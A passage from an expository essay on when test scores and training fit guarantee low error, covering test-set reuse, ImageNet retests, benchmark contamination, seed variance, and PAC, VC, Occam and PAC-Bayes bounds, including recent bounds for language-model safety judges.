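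Most published test scores were obtained without any such protection. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives a way to bound a model's true error afterwards. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and count how many bits of instruction this expert would need to rebuild the model. The expert knows nothing about the test set, so any information that leaked from it into the model must be in the instructions. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, the instructions took 426 bits. The model's measured error on 50,000 images was 4.49% (an answer was wrong if the correct class was not among its top five guesses), and the bound on its true error is 7.39%. A stricter way of counting gives 1,032 bits and a bound of 9.49%.

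### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and retested models from the whole period.

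| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the study | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features (older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best model in the study | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (older method) | ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.1% |

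Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed. The drops are too large to be due to chance, since with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most one point either way.

Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the old test images was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy, although they could not exclude a form of it that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. If overfitting were responsible, the newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had designed them after seeing many more test scores. Instead, each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, so models that scored higher on the original test tended to lose less.

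They found a better explanation in how people had selected the images. Paid workers had marked whether each candidate image showed the intended object. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who said it did, and images with a low frequency tend to be harder for models. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. On the set that matched the original test set's selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most frequently selected images.

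Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the puzzling fall in accuracy on the matched set to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and look like a perfect match. Similarly, some hard images from the candidate pool had looked easy by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimate that correcting for this bias leaves only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall unexplained.

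I think this makes the ImageNet result more worrying for anyone who relies on a test score, even though it largely rules out overfitting to the test set. With the original test's 50,000 images, Hoeffding's margin is 0.6 points. An unnoticed change in image selection, which careful researchers were trying to avoid, lowered accuracy by many times that. The blog post *train test split* (2025) reports that Recht distinguishes *adaptive* overfitting, which comes from looking at the test set too often, from *contextual* overfitting, which occurs when the new data differ from the old.

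Competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams build models for a shared dataset, separate the two problems more cleanly. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. Both parts normally come from the same distribution, so a gap between their scores suggests overfitting or chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions and found little overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence that reusing test data causes it. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and one whose 4,000 or so examples came from just seven people.

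More recent evidence is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that reusing the validation data did some harm in about 40% of automated searches for good training settings.

Reusing a test set does much less harm in practice than in theory. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder algorithm. Recht and colleagues suggest that people may try only a narrow range of similar models. Both explanations depend on how people ordinarily use the test, and a determined attacker would use it differently.

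### Test questions in the training data

A more direct way to break the guarantee is to train on the test questions, which researchers call *contamination*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from so much web text that contamination is hard to avoid. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that web scrapers pick up benchmark files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and that some developers include test questions on purpose. Searching the training data for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks help only temporarily, because people soon copy them into forums and other datasets.

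Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases of them. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while a model that memorized the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the originals by about 19 points relative to the paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty. Training on legitimate examples from the same benchmark had no such effect.

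Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an advantage on the original wording that a second method confirmed. The largest of these advantages was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on a set of school mathematics problems.

Like the ImageNet retest, these results support using leaderboards to compare models, but they give less support to the scores themselves. Xiao and Cheng's method cannot detect contamination that affects all the models equally, and it would miss a developer who also trained on paraphrases. The public models they studied are also several generations old.

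Contamination can reduce the number of informative questions in a test as well as inflate its score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, so much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from a few hard questions that models have not seen. If only 200 of 10,000 questions are still informative, Hoeffding's margin for those 200 is almost 10 points.

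### Small tests and repeated runs

Some popular tests are very small. AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points out of 100. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the *random seed* (the number that determines a program's random choices). Scores on their benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running a model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

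Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models whose developers had reported gains from extra training, and found that the gains fell within the original model's range of scores. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging gives a steadier score on the 30 problems, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few. Hoeffding's margin for 30 examples is about 25 points, and it applies only if the problems are random draws from some larger source.

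Scores also vary when a model is retrained. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the training seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a fixed test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that they had measured. The low score may partly reflect formatting, since that model failed to give its final answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

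The usual error bar for a test of that size, about 3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of test questions. It applies to each of the three models separately and does not indicate how a fourth run would score. A test score certifies only the model tested, not the training recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have to train about 11 models with each of two recipes to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points between the recipes, and about 40 with each to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

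The zero-error rule also applies if we count training runs instead of test examples. If a company trains three models from one recipe and all three turn out well, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of runs turn out badly. A company that retrains its model every month needs to test each new version, because last month's score belongs to a different hypothesis. Even two versions with the same score may behave differently on inputs that the test didn't cover.

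## When does fit to the training data guarantee low error on similar data?

A held-out test certifies one finished model and uses examples that could have gone into training. Learning theory also has guarantees that need only the training examples and cover whichever hypothesis the learner returns. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give such a guarantee directly, because the learner picks its hypothesis for how well it fits those same examples. Theorists get around this by proving a bound that holds simultaneously for every hypothesis the learner could have returned.

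### A bound for a finite class

Suppose a class contains |H| hypotheses and the training set consists of *n* independent draws from D. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error is more than ε. A particular bad hypothesis gets any one example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *n* with probability below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*n*). The class has at most |H| bad hypotheses. Adding up their chances, as in the correction for testing many models, gives the *union bound*: the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|*e*^(−ε*n*). This is no more than δ when

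*n* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class that fits the training data perfectly has a true error of at most ε. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of these hypotheses the learner chooses. Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee, now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in 1984. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" to ε. As Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview*, a PAC learner does not have to find the true rule, even with unlimited data, as long as its error is low.

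A class with one hypothesis for each 100-bit string has 2^100 members, or more than 10^30. The natural logarithm of its size is 69.3. For a true error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or only about 7,200 examples. Each extra bit doubles the class but adds just 69 examples. For a class of one, ln|H| is zero and the formula becomes the zero-error rule for held-out tests.

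A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so by the same formula it needs about 1.1 trillion examples. We can also solve the formula for the error. If the small Inception network from the random-label experiment stores each of its 1,649,402 parameters in 32 bits and fits 50,000 photographs perfectly, the formula gives an upper bound of about 73,000% on its true error, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

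### When no hypothesis is perfect

This guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. Theorists call a problem *realizable* if the class contains a rule with zero true error. Many problems aren't realizable, because two people may label the same blurred photograph differently or the best rule may lie outside the class. *Agnostic* learning doesn't assume realizability, and the learner returns the hypothesis with the lowest training error.

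Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together handle this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a training error within ε of its true error, provided that

*n* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

*Uniform convergence* guarantees that training error and true error are within some ε of each other for all hypotheses in a class at once. Suppose the learner returns the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Its true error is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the best hypothesis in the class. The best hypothesis's training error is at most ε above its own true error. The returned hypothesis therefore has a true error within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

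For 2^100 hypotheses, a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, this takes 365,000 examples, about 50 times as many as in the perfect-fit case. One mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis when a perfect rule exists, but when labels are noisy, the label may be wrong instead. The learner then has to compare error rates, which take far more data to measure. The 7,200 examples of the perfect-fit case still give a looser bound. In the one-sided version that Wilson gives, with equal weight on every hypothesis, the true error is at most 7 points above the training error at the same confidence, so a model that gets 5% of those examples wrong has a true error of at most 12%.

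### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Neither formula works for infinite classes, even very simple ones. For example, the rule "dog if the animal weighs more than *t* kilograms" gives infinitely many hypotheses, one for each value of *t*. But on 1,000 animals of different weights, these hypotheses can produce only 1,001 different labelings, because the labeling depends only on where *t* falls among the weights. Vapnik and Chervonenkis saw that the number of labelings could replace the number of hypotheses.

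A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its hypotheses can label that set in every possible way. Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. The weight rules can give a single animal either label, but they can never call the lighter of two animals a dog and the heavier one a cat, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that draw a flat boundary through a space of *k* measurements have a VC dimension of *k* + 1. The class of all rules on 20 yes-or-no answers has a VC dimension of 2^20, because it can label all 1,048,576 inputs in any way. Some classes have no largest shattered set. For example, rules of the form "inside this convex shape" can shatter any number of points on a circle, because a polygon can pick out any subset of them.

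*Sauer's lemma*, which Aaronson and colleagues state, limits how many different labelings a class of VC dimension *d* can give to *n* inputs. The limit is the number of ways to choose at most *d* of the *n* inputs. With *d* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the limit is about 10^23, out of about 10^301 conceivable labelings.

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for infinite classes. The usual proof uses a second sample of the same size, *n*, as the first. A bad hypothesis that fits the first sample will probably make at least ε*n*/2 mistakes on the second. Because the samples are interchangeable, we can pool them and split the pool again at random. The chance that all those mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−ε*n*/2). The class can label the pooled inputs in only finitely many ways, so the union bound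 applies to those labelings.

The resulting sample size is proportional to (*d*/ε) log(1/(δε)). For example, flat boundaries through a space of 10 measurements have a VC dimension of 11. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the argument gives about 32,000 examples, even though the class is infinite. The theorem holds for every distribution D. A finite VC dimension is also necessary, because no learner has such a guarantee for a class that shatters arbitrarily large sets.

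Large classes need many examples in the worst case. A class that shatters *d* inputs allows every labeling of them, so the no-free-lunch results apply to a learner that has seen only some of those inputs. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to *d*/ε, which nearly matches the upper bound. In the version Skalse quotes, for any learner given fewer than (*d* − 1)/(32ε) examples, there is some problem on which it is likely to fail. For a VC dimension of one billion and an error of 1%, this threshold is about three billion examples.

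Standard neural networks have a finite VC dimension, so all of these theorems apply to them. But their VC dimension is so large that the guarantees require far more data than networks need in practice. It also grows with the number of parameters, even though adding parameters usually improves performance. Skalse attributes this mismatch to the theorems covering the worst case. A given network could express some labeling that it would need an enormous number of examples to learn, but users rarely, if ever, encounter that labeling.

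### Choosing the class

A builder who wants a useful bound has to choose a class of the right size. Suppose the shelter wrote down five candidate classes and then collected 10,000 labelled photographs. The training errors in this table are invented, and the margins come from the one-sided formula at 95% confidence.

| Size of class | Lowest training error | Margin | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
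| 2^10 | 30% | 2.2 points | 32.2% |
| 2^100 | 12% | 6.0 points | 18.0% |
| 2^1,000 | 8% | 18.7 points | 26.7% |
| 2^10,000 | 2% | 58.9 points | 60.9% |
| 2^100,000 | 0% | 186 points | vacuous |

The smallest class has a tight margin but contains no good rule. The largest contains a rule that fits every photograph, but its bound excludes no error rate. The shelter can compare all five classes on the same photographs and keep the one with the lowest bound, as long as it corrects for making five comparisons. It can do this by allowing each class's bound a 1% chance of failing instead of 5%, which raises the second class's bound only from 18.0% to 18.1%.

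The guarantee does not hold for a class chosen after seeing the labels. Suppose the shelter has only 20 photographs, labeled by coin flips, and an analyst's software can compute a million unrelated yes-or-no features of each picture. Any one feature has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels, so there is a 61% chance that at least one does. An analyst who finds such a feature and presents it as a class of one can put |H| = 1 into the perfect-fit formula and report a true error of at most 15%, but the feature's true error is 50%. Counting all million features in |H| gives a valid but useless bound of 84%.

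The calculation's first step uses the probability that a fixed rule fits the sample. This is a mistake because the analyst's rule depended on the sample, and different coin flips would have led to a different feature. The class of cubic rules in Ebtekar and colleagues has the same problem, because they built it around three observations.

People who build networks can make a milder version of this mistake if they try several designs on one training set and then count only the hypotheses in the last design. Choosing the design on a validation set avoids the problem.

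### Bounds that grew with the training set

Counting every possible parameter setting is a crude way to describe a trained network, because training may reach only a few of them. After Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, many theorists tried to prove uniform convergence for smaller classes of networks. They replaced the parameter count with measures such as the distance between a network's trained weights and their random starting values.

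Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds behave as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers, each 1,024 units wide, to recognize handwritten digits, and updated the weights after every example. Training stopped when the score for the right digit exceeded every other score by a margin of at least 10 on 99% of the examples.

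Test error fell in proportion to *n*^(−0.43), where *n* is the number of training examples, but the two leading bounds grew at least as fast as *n*^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times larger. The bounds grew because their numerators, which depend on the size of the weights, grew faster than the √*n* in their denominators. The weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as *n*^0.4, and another factor, which measures how much the layers can amplify an input, grew in proportion to *n*.

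Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same starting point on two independent samples, to see whether they ended up near each other. The distance between them also grew with sample size, so a class centred on the typical trained network would have helped little. This growth is more troubling than a bound that is merely large, because bounds based on parameter counts, though also vacuous for such networks, do fall as data accumulates.

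### A learner that generalizes where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a better choice of class could make the approach work. They defined the smallest class that could work, which contains only the hypotheses the learner returns on typical training sets, and constructed a problem on which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

Each input in their problem has a label of +1 or −1 and two parts. The signal is a short list of numbers that determines the label, and the noise is a very long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and adds the results to get its weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sign of the total.

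Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise numbers per input. The table shows roughly what each part contributes to the total, counting contributions towards the correct label as positive.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about −28 |

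The learner fits every training example and misclassifies only about 0.004% of fresh inputs. But its weights contain a copy of each training example's noise. If someone flips the sign of that noise in every training example but keeps the labels, the learner's hypothesis misclassifies all of them.

Reversed training sets are just as probable as the originals because the noise is symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small share δ of unlucky training sets, but we must exclude the same sets for every hypothesis. To separate every set from its reversed twin, we would have to exclude one from each pair, or half of the total probability. If δ is at most 25%, some set and its twin both remain. The hypothesis learned from one has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the other, so a uniform convergence bound has to allow for a gap of almost 100% between true error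 and error on a training set.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained network. The network had to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, each input point was on. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although nobody had trained it to. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. Random test inputs almost never land in these distortions.

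The result concerns only what theorists can prove from the training set by this method. It does not cast doubt on the model itself, and a held-out test could still certify that the model has low error on similar data.

### Limits of the result, and the replies

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge several limits to their results. Their proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. Users worry only about true error being higher than training error, and the proof doesn't cover a bound on that direction alone. They argue, however, that existing techniques in effect prove two-sided bounds, including some presented as one-sided. Their results also don't rule out that such bounds could succeed when training explicitly penalizes large weights. In their experiments, the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

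Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, argued further for one-sided bounds. The hypothesis that makes two-sided bounds fail has low true error but high error on a training set it wasn't learned from, which they called "not a particularly concerning failure mode". They confirmed that two-sided uniform convergence fails in linear regression with noisy labels and many irrelevant features. But uniform convergence works there if the bound has to cover only hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly and have small weights, and both conditions are needed.

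The finite-class bound at the start of this section also covers only hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly. A reversed training set doesn't weaken such a bound, because the hypothesis doesn't fit that set. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to a much wider range of regression problems with normally distributed inputs, and uses it to explain benign overfitting.

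A different reply keeps two-sided uniform convergence but applies it to a stand-in for the learned hypothesis. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) illustrates this with a learner that classifies strings of bits by whether most of the bits are 0. It is always right, except on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 1,000 training strings of 40 bits, its true error is at most about one in a billion, but the uniform bound is almost 100%.

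The stand-in is what the learner would produce if we replaced some bits of each training string with random ones. It has the same true error on average, but it no longer depends closely enough on particular strings to fail on all their mirror images. By Negrea and colleagues' formula, replacing 20 of the 40 bits gives a bound of about 0.7% on the average gap between true and training error, and replacing 30 gives about 0.0005%. The difficulty is finding a suitable stand-in. The structure of this problem makes the choice obvious, but nothing comparable is known in advance for a large trained network.

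Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, questioned how much the two-spheres example shows about networks in general. They analysed infinitely wide networks and traced the failure to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final score. If the bias starts too small, the network relies on a point's direction from the centre when only its distance matters. A larger bias removed the effect completely, both in theory and in ordinary networks, and so did enough extra data. They conclude that the failure comes from this dataset and doesn't carry over directly to others. That weakens the conjecture about tiny distortions, but it doesn't affect the linear problem, because Nagarajan and Kolter proved that case without training a network.

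Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that one-sided bounds also fail if a single bound has to work for a whole family of problems, such as every direction in which the signal might point. This requirement is stronger than Nagarajan and Kolter's, but reasonable, because someone designing a bound doesn't know the true rule beforehand.

Glasgow and colleagues also proved that classifiers can generalize well where uniform convergence fails, both for the linear problem and for a small neural network. Their proof relies on the margin by which a classifier gets its training examples right. Classifiers whose margin is close to the largest possible have almost no error on fresh inputs, while one with half that margin may fail completely. The classifiers with near-maximal margin contain a part that has learned the signal and a part that has memorized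 the data. The memorizing part makes uniform convergence fail but has little effect on the output for a fresh input.

These replies show that uniform convergence is more flexible than the 2019 result suggested, but they succeed mostly in linear regression and in problems built for the purpose. They don't provide a useful bound for a large network trained in the ordinary way. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) proposes modifying uniform convergence or developing new tools, and suggests using unlabelled data to learn about D.

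Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track how each training step changes a network's outputs instead of using uniform convergence. They prove that any error left in the directions that training cannot move has no effect on test predictions. Where training does move the outputs, consistent patterns build up in proportion to training time, while the random fluctuations from using small batches of examples grow only with the square root of training time. In one experiment, they calculated the changes in the test outputs from the changes in the training outputs, and the correlation with the actual changes was 0.991. The calculation requires a record of the path that training took, so it can explain a particular run but cannot provide a guarantee before the run begins.

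The formulas in this section allow the same gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis in a class, so all the strange labelings a network could express widen the gap for whichever hypothesis it learns. The union bound also permits a different gap for each hypothesis. Skalse suggests assuming that some of the functions a network might have to learn are more probable than others. Wilson favours bounds that give each hypothesis its own weight, fixed before anyone sees the data, so that the gap depends on the hypothesis the learner returns and not on the size of the class.

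## Does a shorter description make a hypothesis safer to trust?

The union bound adds up one small chance of failure for each hypothesis. In the finite-class formulas those chances were equal, but the proof works as long as their total stays below δ. Before seeing any data, the designer of a learner can give some hypotheses a larger share of δ than others, which makes the bounds for those hypotheses tighter. Designers often give the largest shares to the hypotheses that take the fewest bits to write down.

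### The Occam bound

Suppose the designer gives each hypothesis its own string of 0s and 1s, with no string forming the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a string ends. A hypothesis whose string has *L* bits gets the weight 2^(−*L*). These weights add up to at most 1. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin, writing a 0 or a 1 for each toss, until the digits spell one of the strings. The chance of spelling a particular string of *L* bits is 2^(−*L*), and the tosses can end at only one string.

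Each hypothesis now gets the share δ × 2^(−*L*) of the allowed failure probability. As in the finite-class proof, a hypothesis with a true error above ε fits *n* training examples perfectly with probability at most *e*^(−ε*n*). This probability equals the hypothesis's share when ε = (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n*. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly satisfies the *Occam bound*:

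True error ≤ (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

Blumer and colleagues published an early version of the Occam bound in 1987. If a class has 2^100 hypotheses and each gets a 100-bit string, the bound is the same as the finite-class formula. But it also works for infinite classes, and the only code length in it is that of the hypothesis the learner returns.

Some useful codes are very short. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) started from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that labels text as safe or unsafe. They kept those weights fixed and trained an *adaptor*, a small set of adjustments that fits an existing model to a new task. Their smallest adaptor has one number for each of the model's 32 layers. Each number is −1, 0 or 1, which takes 2 bits, and all the layers share a 16-bit scale that multiplies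 them, for a total of 80 bits. If every layer had its own scale, the total would be 576 bits.

The table shows what the Occam bound gives at 95% confidence if a model makes no errors on 10,000 training examples.

| What the code describes | Length in bits | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule chosen in advance | 0 | 0.03% |
| Adaptor with one shared scale | 80 | 0.58% |
| Adaptor with a scale for each layer | 576 | 4.0% |
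| A small adaptor of the standard kind | 800,000 | vacuous (5,500%) |
| All 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each | 128 billion | vacuous (about 890 million %) |

The first row is the zero-error rule for held-out tests. The 80-bit figure assumes that every possible adaptor has a code of exactly 80 bits. If the lengths vary, Lamb and colleagues' method adds 11 bits to state the length, which raises the bound to 0.66%. Certifying an error of 1% with the 128-billion-bit code would take about 8.9 trillion labelled examples, and the model would have to get every one right.

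The 80-bit code can be so short because its reader already has the base model. The base model's bits don't count, provided its developers fixed it without using the 10,000 examples. If they trained it on those examples, the bound no longer holds, however short the adaptor's code is. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the base models' training data. Outsiders can't check the training data of most commercial models for benchmarks.

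When the hypothesis makes some errors, the one-sided formula from the previous section applies, with *L* ln 2 in place of the logarithm of the class size. The true error is then at most the training error plus √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)). For the 80-bit adaptor and 10,000 examples, this margin is 5.4 percentage points.

### PAC-Bayes

The Occam bound is a special case of a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which covers a learner that spreads weight over many hypotheses. The designer fixes weights *P*, the *prior*, before seeing the data. The learner then chooses new weights *Q*, the *posterior*, by any method, and draws a hypothesis at random according to *Q* for each prediction.

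The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(*Q*‖*P*), takes the place of code length. For each hypothesis, take the natural logarithm of its weight under *Q* divided by its weight under *P*, and then average these logarithms over draws from *Q*. A slightly loosened form of the theorem that Lamb and colleagues use states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible *Q* satisfies

True error ≤ training error + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln((2 + √(2*n*))/δ)) / (2*n*))

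where both errors are averages over hypotheses drawn from *Q*. If *Q* puts all its weight on one hypothesis with an *L*-bit code, the divergence is at most *L* ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

Spreading the weight over many hypotheses can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the prior is equal over 2^100 hypotheses, and 2^90 of them do well on 10,000 examples. A learner that picks one of these has a divergence of 100 ln 2 and a margin of 6.2 points. A learner that spreads its weight equally over all 2^90 has a divergence of 10 ln 2 and a margin of 2.7 points. Its divergence is smaller because naming the group takes 10 bits, while naming one hypothesis takes 100. This is useful for networks in which many parameter settings work about equally well.

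### Bounds for language models in 2026

Lamb and colleagues used their adaptors to certify *safety judges*, which are language models that read another model's response to a prompt and decide whether it is safe. They tested five judges on four sets of labelled examples. The standard kind of adaptor, known as LoRA, gave a vacuous bound in every case. Even on BeaverTails, the largest set, with 300,567 examples, the LoRA adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. On the same set, the adaptors with a single shared scale gave bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the true error. However, the compression raised these judges' error rates on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with the LoRA judges.

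Most of the certified error on BeaverTails comes from the judges' mistakes on the training examples. BeaverTails has so many examples that an 80-bit code adds only about one percentage point to the bound. The smallest set has only 792, so the same code would give a bound of about 8% even for a judge that made no training errors.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the method to models that learn to solve problems. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, a program checks them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that passed. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same hypothesis can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhu, Alur and Kang handle this by drawing all the random numbers in advance and treating them as part of the input. The answer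 is then a fixed function of the prompt and the random numbers, so the usual proof applies.

The bound depends on the final hypothesis, not on how the learner found it, so the learner can search with a large adaptor and still end with a small one. Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher with a large adaptor, then trained a student with a tiny adaptor to imitate the teacher word by word on the student's own answers, and rounded the student's numbers to five levels. On average, the student's adaptor compressed to about 1/15,000 the size of the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

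Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each domain had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's. The guarantees therefore show that training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. When they trained the tiny adaptor directly, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

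Adaptor codes describe only a small change to an existing model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found short codes for whole language models of up to a billion parameters by describing the training process instead of the final weights. Earlier researchers had rounded the final weights to about 4 bits each, which gives a billion-parameter model a code of about 4 billion bits however little it has learned.

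The method uses two models, a teacher that trains on real text and a student. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, and a selection rule picks one so that the picked batches look like the teacher's output. The student then trains on that batch. Anyone with the same starting model and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only has to record the number of the chosen batch at each step. When the student and teacher nearly agree, an early candidate is usually good enough, and its number takes few bits. On average, each step adds about KL(teacher‖student) bits to the code, plus a small overhead.

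Producing such a code would usually take far too long, because a choice that takes 40 bits to encode requires searching through about a trillion candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead calculated the code's length without writing it out, which is enough because the bound only requires that a code of that length exist.

With 20 units of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the code took roughly 1 bit per parameter. This gave better bounds than 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did not reduce accuracy. In one experiment, models learned from 2 billion characters of web text, read one character at a time. The guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A loss of 1.38 means that the model typically gives the correct next character a probability of about 25%, compared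 with 1% for guessing at random among the 96 possible characters. The bounds improved with model size because larger models reached the same loss with a shorter code, whereas bounds that count parameters get worse as models grow.

For a company that wants to certify a single model, a held-out test is often simpler and tighter than a compression bound. Someone with the 300,567 BeaverTails examples could keep 10,000 for testing, get a margin of 1.4 points, and use the more accurate LoRA judge. Compression bounds are more useful when labels are too scarce to set any aside. Unlike a test score, they also help explain generalization, because they connect it to a measurable property of what the model learned.

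### What these certificates exclude

All of these guarantees cover only data from the same source as the training data. Lamb and colleagues assume that the examples used for certification and those encountered in use are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution may contain hostile inputs, and one of their four sets consists of attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers. But they explicitly exclude changes to the model whose responses the judge evaluates, the settings that control how that model selects words, its *system prompt* (the standing instructions from its operator) or the mix of prompts that users send. After such a change, someone has to recalculate the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution, so a company that edits its system prompt weekly would need a new certificate each time.

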